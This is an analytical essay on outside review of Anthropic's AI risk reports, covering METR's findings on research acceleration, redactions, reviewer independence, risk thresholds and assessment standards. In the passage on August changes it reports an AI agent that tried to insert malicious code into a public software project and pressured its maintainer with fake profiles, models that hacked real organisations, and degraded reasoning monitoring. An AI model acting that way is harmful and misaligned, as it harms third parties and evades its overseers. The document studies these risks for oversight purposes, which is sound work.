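METR considered the small sample and selective follow-up minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also had a minor objection to the survey's wording, which might have encouraged answers that made the model look weaker. The title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't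 expect to see".

Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it expected a model to automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, for example from trials or expert comparisons in several sciences. If a model automated some part of weapons research before AI research, a survey of AI researchers would not detect it.

### Acceleration before full automation

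The survey may also have addressed the wrong question, however well it was conducted. Anthropic worries that automated research could make progress dangerously fast, and METR pointed out that this could happen while people still did part of the work. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while humans chose the overall direction.

Suppose people spend 10% of a project's time choosing the direction and 90% carrying it out. If AI makes the latter work ten times faster, the project takes 19% of the original time (10% + 9%), so research moves about five times faster even though researchers still set the direction. Evidence that full automation is far away would not rule out this speedup. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

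METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. Its agreement depended substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's analysis of internal use and private examples of the model's mistakes helped, but were not enough by themselves.

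This is a reasonable way to decide whether a claim is true, but it makes the severity grades hard to compare. METR rated none of the issues as critical, but said it might have rated some that way without the outside evidence. The same survey could therefore get a worse grade in a report on a model that the public had never used. Anthropic now has several such models, and a reviewer of those would have to rely on the company for all its reassurance.

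### Original and updated reviews

METR wrote two versions of the May review, as it had in March for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (METR, 2026). The original covered Anthropic's text as of 27 April. In the updated version, METR took account of revisions it expected Anthropic to make, and dropped one significant issue and one minor one.

The significant issue was a miscount. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In fact, 15 people put the chance that it did below 50%, and one of the five people Anthropic had followed up with never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear, and so had no remaining objection to how it presented the evidence. The objections to the answer options, to staff calibration and to the neglect of partial automation remained, because better wording could not resolve them.

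METR recommends that readers use the original review, which describes the report as METR received it. That seems right, because if a reviewer published only its opinion of the corrected text, readers would not learn what the company had got wrong or whether it would have noticed the errors without help. In the pilot, readers learned the number of earlier issues but not what most of them were.

Mowshowitz reported another example in October, in which METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

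### The pace of research inside Anthropic

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much larger study of the acceleration it had accused Anthropic of neglecting. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff also examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use.

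METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement was how fast Anthropic's models improved on a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Private access affected this number because three of the models behind the recent progress were internal. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7.

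The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are outside the 95% interval, so the choice of method matters at least as much as noise in the scores. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

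METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that help from AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. If the total speed-up is a factor of two, AI would be responsible for a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet do the research alone, so this was the kind of acceleration that the February argument had left out.

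Employees using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress unless the estimates are much too high or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits the pace. METR found these results difficult to interpret and used them alongside benchmark trends and computing data, which is sounder than basing a conclusion mainly on a staff survey.

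Most of the METR staff on the project agreed on a doubling, but substantial uncertainty and disagreement remained after they had seen the internal evidence. The team found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. A team that had left after three weeks might have published one of those earlier views with some confidence.

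The estimate also has limits that even full access would not remove. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might apply only to tasks a computer can grade automatically. Progress on messier work could be slower.

### Public and private versions of a report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covered the August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a personal comment, which Mowshowitz quotes, that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

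METR read both the public version of Anthropic's report and a private one, and the two gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

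Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. "Roughly two, and possibly more" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have discovered this, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers the private version.

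### Redactions

For the pilot, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four tests:

1. Scope: how much had Anthropic removed, and of what kind?
2. Justification: did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
3. Balance: did the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: did any redaction affect METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

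The pilot did well on all four. Anthropic had removed a small amount of technical detail about topics such as data filtering and training methods, to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. It marked every cut in place, so readers knew that the rest was complete.

The material redactions concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on that information when it agreed that the verdict also covered Opus 4.1. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic described in general terms what it had shared. A reader who accepts this conclusion is trusting METR's reading of the figures, some of which METR trusted Anthropic to calculate.

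In November, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

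Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

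The safety argument is serious, because a detailed explanation of how to accelerate AI research is also a set of instructions. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have published more without competitors. Under the pilot's four tests, the November redactions might pass the one on justification, but they were clearly large and material.

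Redactions are also a bigger problem for readers when the hidden evidence is ambiguous. If a company hides a single number and a reviewer confirms that it is below a limit, another competent reviewer would probably confirm the same thing. In November, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

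One remedy would be to give a second team the same access and have it write down its conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two agreed, readers would depend less on either team's judgement. The private evidence would stay inside a small group, though Anthropic would have to trust more people with it.

### Missing information

Assessors outside the company often have no information on some point that matters. They should make a best guess if they want the most accurate estimate of risk, but they may prefer to mark the company down for not disclosing the information if they want companies to disclose more.

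A good guess already includes some penalty for silence, because companies with good news are more likely to share it. Suppose half of all developers protect their models well against theft, and 80% of those publish details, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 100 developers, 10 with strong protection and 40 with weak protection stay silent, so a silent developer has a 20% chance of having strong protection.

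Silence is weaker evidence of poor protection when developers have good reasons for secrecy. Suppose only 30% of the well-protected developers publish details, because details might help thieves, and the figure for the others is still 20%. Then 35 well-protected and 40 poorly protected developers stay silent, so a silent developer has a 47% chance of being well protected. An assessor who treated every silent developer as poorly protected would be wrong about nearly half of them.

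METR's grading scheme lets it mark a company down for poor information and still give its own view of the risk in a separate column for agreement. If there were only one score, readers would not know whether a low score meant that the company was dangerous or merely secretive. But a company may care only about agreement. If so, a poor grade for evidence gives it little reason to change as long as METR keeps agreeing that the risk is low.

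### Access and independence

Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access to models, and they also give it free usage. According to Bot Mutiny, most of METR's free usage from Anthropic in the autumn went to analysing data for the assessment.

A company that can withdraw a reviewer's access has influence over the reviewer, even if it never threatens to do so. METR would find it hard to do this work if Anthropic stopped inviting it, and a harsh review might make other companies less willing to let it in. METR's record is some evidence that it has not been unduly cautious. It wrote that one of Anthropic's conclusions was inadequately supported and, weeks before the company planned to sell its shares to the public, that a public report understated a risk-relevant trend. But outsiders can't tell what METR would have written if its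 access had been guaranteed.

Anthropic checked METR's pilot review before publication and changed nothing. METR understood that the check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. For the May review, Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication, but did neither. METR wants to limit such rights to redaction. A veto is more harmful than redaction even when unused, because readers would never learn about a suppressed review. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that the May review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice.

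In November, METR had stronger rights to disclose what Anthropic had removed, but Anthropic removed much more. McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and nothing METR has published contradicts him. But under the Center for Democracy & Technology's test, independence also depends on who controls the disclosure of findings, and Anthropic controlled most of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

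Someone other than the company's management could commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least request one next time. A reviewer that answered to the Trust would have less reason to please the executives whose decisions it was judging, though it would still need their cooperation to see the data.

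Access also affects what work a reviewer can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the company's monitoring of its AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). By contrast, METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report when it reviewed the misalignment section. Both count as outside review, but a favourable result from the first kind deserves more weight.

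### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this difference in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their four AI Assurance Levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited period, at level 1, to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, at level 4. A high level means that the company would find it hard to mislead the auditor, not that its models are safe. A thorough audit could well conclude that they are dangerous.

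METR's reviews seem closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. Each had an end date, and METR usually had to trust Anthropic that the data were complete. The November assessment had far more interviews than the pilot, but METR still got its interviews and data through a company that had chosen to cooperate. To get near the top, a reviewer would need ways to detect records a company had altered or left out, such as direct access to the systems that produce them.

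In September 2026, when its chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, outside assessors who would work within the company. This would be closer to continuous review. On 5 November, McCandlish said that METR's work on acceleration was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it. He called that work a good illustration of why such evaluators were a good idea, but did not name any evaluators or say what access they would have.

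Evaluators embedded in a company could catch changes that periodic reviews miss. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. A review that took the usual two or three months could therefore be out of date before it was published. Embedded evaluators would not have to negotiate for each document, and could see a problem while there was still time to delay a deployment.

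Much depends on terms Anthropic has not yet made public. If the company chooses the evaluators, can dismiss them and can redact whatever they write, the evaluators may learn more than METR did without the public learning any more than before. Evaluators who stay a long time may also come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside. Financial auditors face the same problem, and US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over the role after five years.

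## How the verdict guides decisions and is revised

Whether a company should release a model depends on both the estimated risk and how much risk is acceptable. Deciding how much is acceptable takes a value judgement as well as evidence.

Boards that accept the same risk estimate can still make different decisions. Suppose an assessor concludes that a release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills ten million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. A board with a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would refuse. A board that compares itself with competitors might approve if their models already create a 1 in 100 chance a year, because the release would raise the existing risk by only about 1 percent. A board that weighs risks against benefits might approve if it expected the model to save more than 1,000 lives a year, perhaps through medical research.

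### Rules for accepting risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances if it is above 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

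The leading AI developers set no such numerical limit on catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead require safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and an internal body must find that case adequate before general release. The effect of these rules depends largely on what "sufficiently" and "adequate" mean, which each company decides for itself.

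Anthropic used to have a similar rule. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026 because rivals might not show the same restraint. Its thresholds are now recommendations for the whole industry, and for its own models it considers whether the benefits justify the risks. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, but the policy does not require it to.

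| Developer | Main test | Allowance for competitors | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards are sufficient for the threshold reached | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, which the board can overrule |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The safety case for each threshold is adequate | Notes that its safeguards have less value if others do not adopt similar ones | Internal governance bodies |
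| Anthropic (July 2026) | Benefits justify risks | May count marginal risk | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, joined by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans on marginal risk |

In all three, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough.

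### Thresholds that move

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy depends mainly on trust, because its central principle is flexibility and Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

Three months later, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The new wording covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, which Anthropic said tracked the threat better. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give relevant attackers significant help. The models may well, therefore, have crossed the old threshold.

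For models past that threshold, Anthropic recommends security at roughly level four of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. That level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hacking groups. Mowshowitz notes that in August Anthropic still treated attacks by nation states as outside the scope of its protections. If the old wording had stayed in force, Anthropic would probably have had to admit that it did not meet the standard it recommends to everyone.

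Anthropic also made an earlier change at a convenient time. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stronger security standard had to stop, and it first released models under that standard the same month.

The new threshold for weapons may still be the better one. Mowshowitz accepts that a policy nobody could ever relax would have to start out lenient. But he thinks rules should be much harder to change than they are now, especially when a decision is pending, and that developers should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it would be harmless in a particular case. He expects them to find a way round it instead. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but has technically crossed no threshold, so he takes the documents seriously but doesn't expect developers to follow them to the letter.

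Crossing a threshold does not necessarily mean that the present risk is high. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, at double the pace it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed this threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. It most fears an increase in effective computing power of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

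### The February verdicts

The February report gave a verdict for each of the four categories of risk.

| Category | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible | No sign of coherent dangerous goals; monitoring and security |
| Automated research | Very low | Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to automate research fully |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, vetting and security on the stronger models |
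| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Limited abilities of current models |

The last verdict was the least secure. On one set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. In a separate trial on reconstructing a difficult virus, experts using the model made an average of 5.6 critical errors, well above the average of 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the danger. But Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help would matter most to an attacker.

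The developer had not extended its strongest filters to every use that could contribute to a novel weapon, because that might obstruct valuable research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would do society more good than harm. A rule based only on risk would not account for this trade-off.

### The cost-benefit test

From the four verdicts, Anthropic went on to claim that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The argument runs as follows:

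1. The risks from its models are low in every category.
2. Being among the leading developers lets Anthropic do good that it could not do otherwise.
3. Its work may also speed up other developers, and it is unclear whether this makes the world safer or more dangerous.
4. The benefits outweigh the risks.

Anthropic said it can provide three kinds of benefit. It can direct AI towards especially useful work, and it cited tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days and discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits. It can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can also inform governments and the public with more authority than an organisation without a leading model, for example by supporting SB 53, a Californian law on AI transparency.

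The second of these is the best reason for a safety-minded company to compete. A filter that works in a laboratory may be too slow or annoying for millions of customers, and a company with a popular product is well placed to discover the problem and fix it. Rivals are also more likely to adopt a safeguard if they see a successful company using it.

But Anthropic did very little to weigh the benefits against the risks. It did not estimate the size of either, so readers cannot tell how much the risks would have to grow before the answer changed. A discount for charities is worth something, but it would not offset even a small increase in the chance of a global catastrophe.

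The third step could also change the verdict. Anthropic listed several ways it might speed up other developers: they might copy its models' outputs, learn from leaked ideas, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation. But Anthropic also suggested that it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might be safer if it arrived before computing hardware became even more plentiful. It did not decide which effects were larger. The benefits depend on Anthropic staying competitive, which also puts pressure on other developers. If the harm from acceleration is large, it could outweigh everything on the list.

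Anthropic also has a strong interest in the answer, because its staff and investors would gain from a decision to continue. People who never use its products would share the danger. Mowshowitz sees both sides of the argument, but he writes of the August version, "They would think that," and adds that the company obviously cannot be objective. Anthropic says its position is not something to preserve "at all costs", but it names no level of risk at which it would give that position up.

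A rough argument about benefits may be enough while risks are low. Anthropic expects the section on benefits to matter more if risks rise. By then the company would probably have more revenue to lose, and its managers would be under more pressure to find that the benefits are large. An outside body could set the test in advance by asking Anthropic for ranges for the risk and for the benefits that would be lost without the company, and for the point at which it would stop.

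### What changed by August

The August report raised the rating for misalignment to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The public learned on 30 July that Anthropic's models had hacked three real organisations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, describes a further case that the UK's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August. An agent running on Mythos 5 had reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it.

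All this came out after the report's coverage date of 15 July, but Anthropic took it into account. That seems right, since a reader in August wants the best available judgement of the models, and the coverage date should not be a reason to ignore bad news.

Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. This distinction is odd, because if uncertainty makes a catastrophe more likely than the arguments imply, then the risk is higher, whatever the arguments support. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the total risk cannot be lower than any of its parts, and Anthropic rated one part, misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, as "low" by itself.

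The rating was controversial inside the company. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it review a draft of the report. The model wrote that senior people had argued on both sides and that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called this criticism fair and published it.

Other disclosures weakened the evidence behind the rating. Anthropic relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, which training pressure can make less revealing. It found that this reasoning had accidentally influenced the training signal in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It had believed it had removed almost all sources of this problem, but then found more. It thought the problem had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

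For automated research, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and was less confident in it, mainly because it had less evidence. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios. A newer test, in which models diagnose past technical problems at Anthropic, still left room for higher scores. Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

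### The gap in biological safeguards

The clearest correction concerned Anthropic's filters against misuse for biological weapons, which did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside companies had vetted them, but often too loosely to exclude even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. The setting that turned off the filters also prevented any review of the conversations.

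After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the affected conversations. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards, and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the authorised attempts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

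This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although how reassuring depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed a dangerous conversation. Reading a random sample of the conversations it had not flagged would have helped to estimate that rate. Anthropic drew the broader conclusion that there were now more likely to be other similar gaps it did not know about. It restated the February risk as "low" instead of "very low".

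### Whether February was wrong

A verdict that turns out to be too low may have been reasonable on the evidence its author had, or unreasonable because the author failed to look. The February verdict on known weapons seems closer to the second case. The gap had been open for about nine months, and every fact needed to find it was inside the company. Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms as a possible source of risk, so weighing the rest of the evidence more carefully would not have corrected the mistake.

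The February verdict on sabotage is harder to judge. It covered Opus 4.6 and older models, so incidents with later models do not show that it was wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Mowshowitz describes that total as the number of times a model had unintended internet access, but in the congressional letters it is the number of runs reviewed. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates the runs covered, or confirmed that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence the review provides about the models the verdict covered.

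For automated research, the later change to "low" partly vindicates METR's objection that the report's evidence did not support "very low".

Smaller errors can matter too. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a statement about its monitoring. The statement had overstated the testing, in which testers tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers can see the correction in the report's dated list of changes, whereas a silent edit would have hidden the error.

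In its September assessment of the hacking incidents, Anthropic said it had made its monitoring more thorough and its training and testing environments better protected. It also said it would publish regular updates between system cards on what it learned about its models' behaviour.

### Scoring verdicts about rare events

A year without a catastrophe barely helps to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, so an assessor's track record has to come from more frequent events. Risk ratings given in words are even harder to check. Mowshowitz would lean towards calling the August risk from misalignment "medium", but nobody has defined the difference between "low" and "medium", so no future event could show whether he or Anthropic was right.

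One solution is to score the factual claims that support the verdict. For example, a developer could state that its filters cover all traffic except traffic from customers it has vetted. Someone with access to its systems could check this on the day of publication, and the claim would have been false in February.

Near misses are another source of evidence. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied failures at nuclear plants that could have damaged the reactor core. For each one, analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had broken. An event that ends harmlessly can therefore be strong evidence against the earlier claim that a plant was safe.

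The risk from the contractor gap could be estimated the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would try to use an unfiltered model for a biological attack. Among 50,000 people, the chance of at least one such person is about 5%. If the model's help had a 1% chance of turning that attempt into a catastrophe, the gap created a risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If Anthropic had given a number for "very low", a reader could compare the two. The clean search of the transcripts would not change this estimate much, because the estimate measures the danger while the gap was open, not what anyone did with it.

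If an assessor nearly always raises old risk estimates when revising them, the original estimates were probably too low. Suppose an assessor puts a deployment's risk at 0.1% but sees a 20% chance of discovering a serious gap within six months, which would raise the estimate to 0.4%. If the assessor finds no gap, the estimate will stay at 0.1%. The average of the later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is (0.2 × 0.4%) + (0.8 × 0.1%), or 0.16%, so the assessor should say 0.16% now.

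This test applies only to new estimates for the same deployment, since a more capable model may really be more dangerous than the last. Anthropic has one clear case, the restated verdict on weapons, and one case is not enough to establish a bias. But the repeated discoveries of leaked reasoning also suggest one. The first estimate should include an allowance for undiscovered faults.

### Delaying a release

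An assessor may be unable to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason to delay, which is more cautious than delaying only when there is proof of danger. Even so, SecureBio had too little time for a full set of biological tests.

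Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 internal is less clearly the result of a risk assessment. Mowshowitz gives several plausible reasons for it, including that Anthropic may have built the model specially for internal work. But Anthropic did review the model before letting its staff use it widely, and began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than normal and drew mostly on earlier versions of the model, so Anthropic reached its verdict before some of the best evidence was available.

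Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risks of sabotage or accelerated research inside the company. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if other companies slowed down while it carried on internally. For these internal risks, the decision that matters is whether to train the model and use it inside the company, which a developer can decide months before the public hears of the model.

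## Standards for a sound assessment

Catastrophes are too rare to show which assessors are right, so standards for how assessors work matter a great deal. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems and fit general-purpose models poorly. Three other documents are more useful: a code of practice for complying with EU law, a directive for US intelligence analysts, and a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models.

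### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led its drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones on the EU market.

A company that signs the Code must analyse at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model, gathers other information such as records of past incidents, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Anthropic's August report had no category for cyberattacks, but a report under the Code would need one.

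The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, individually and overall. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin that accounts for factors such as weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A company that has already found one of its verdicts too low, as Anthropic did with known weapons, has reason to widen the margin. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

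The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report must justify the decision in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

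The chapter leaves the hardest choices to the company, which sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. The company can express a risk as a word, a cell in a matrix or a probability. It must judge the overall risk, but the chapter gives no method for combining the separate risks. Two companies could therefore follow every step and reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

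There is also an exemption from outside testing for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The company can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. The chapter is unclear on whether an exempted model can be the comparison for the next one. If it can, a series of minor gains could add up to a large one.

### Directive 203

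Intelligence analysts also have to reach judgements from incomplete evidence, some of which an adversary may have planted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, first issued standards for their work in 2007. It revised them in 2015 and 2023, according to its page on *IC Analytic Standards*. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203), contains nine standards of analytic "tradecraft".

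Several of these standards apply directly to risk reports. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, and should explain which ones matter most to the main judgements. They must separate information from assumptions. If an assumption is the "linchpin" of an argument, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must consider other plausible explanations, especially when an unlikely event could have a large impact. They should also acknowledge important evidence against their conclusion.

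Analysts must express likelihood using one of two sets of seven terms, each with a defined range. For example, "unlikely" means 20–45% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The lowest band is 1–5%, so this scale, like the IPCC's, would need smaller bands for catastrophic risks. Analysts also must not give a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

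Directive 203 requires analysts who return to a topic to explain whether their judgement has changed, and why. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why its verdict on sabotage barely changed between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though several of its ratings had fallen.

The directive does not cover how much risk to accept, because the analysts' customers decide that. It forbids analysts from letting a preference for a policy influence their judgements. This rule is harder for an AI developer to follow, because the company that writes the risk report also wants to release the model.

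### STREAM

A risk report is only as informative as the test results it contains. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Most concern the test itself, including how many questions it had, how the testers drew out the model's abilities and how well human experts did. Five concern interpretation. A developer should link its conclusion to the evidence, state what results would have changed it, predict how the model's performance might improve, disclose how long staff had to consider the results, and describe any notable disagreements.

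In one invented example, a developer decides before testing how to interpret a model's score. It registers that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that the model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower probably lacks the skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would need to run further tests.

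*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. Those seven included stating concretely what would have falsified the report's conclusions.

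Missing details can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between the two models.

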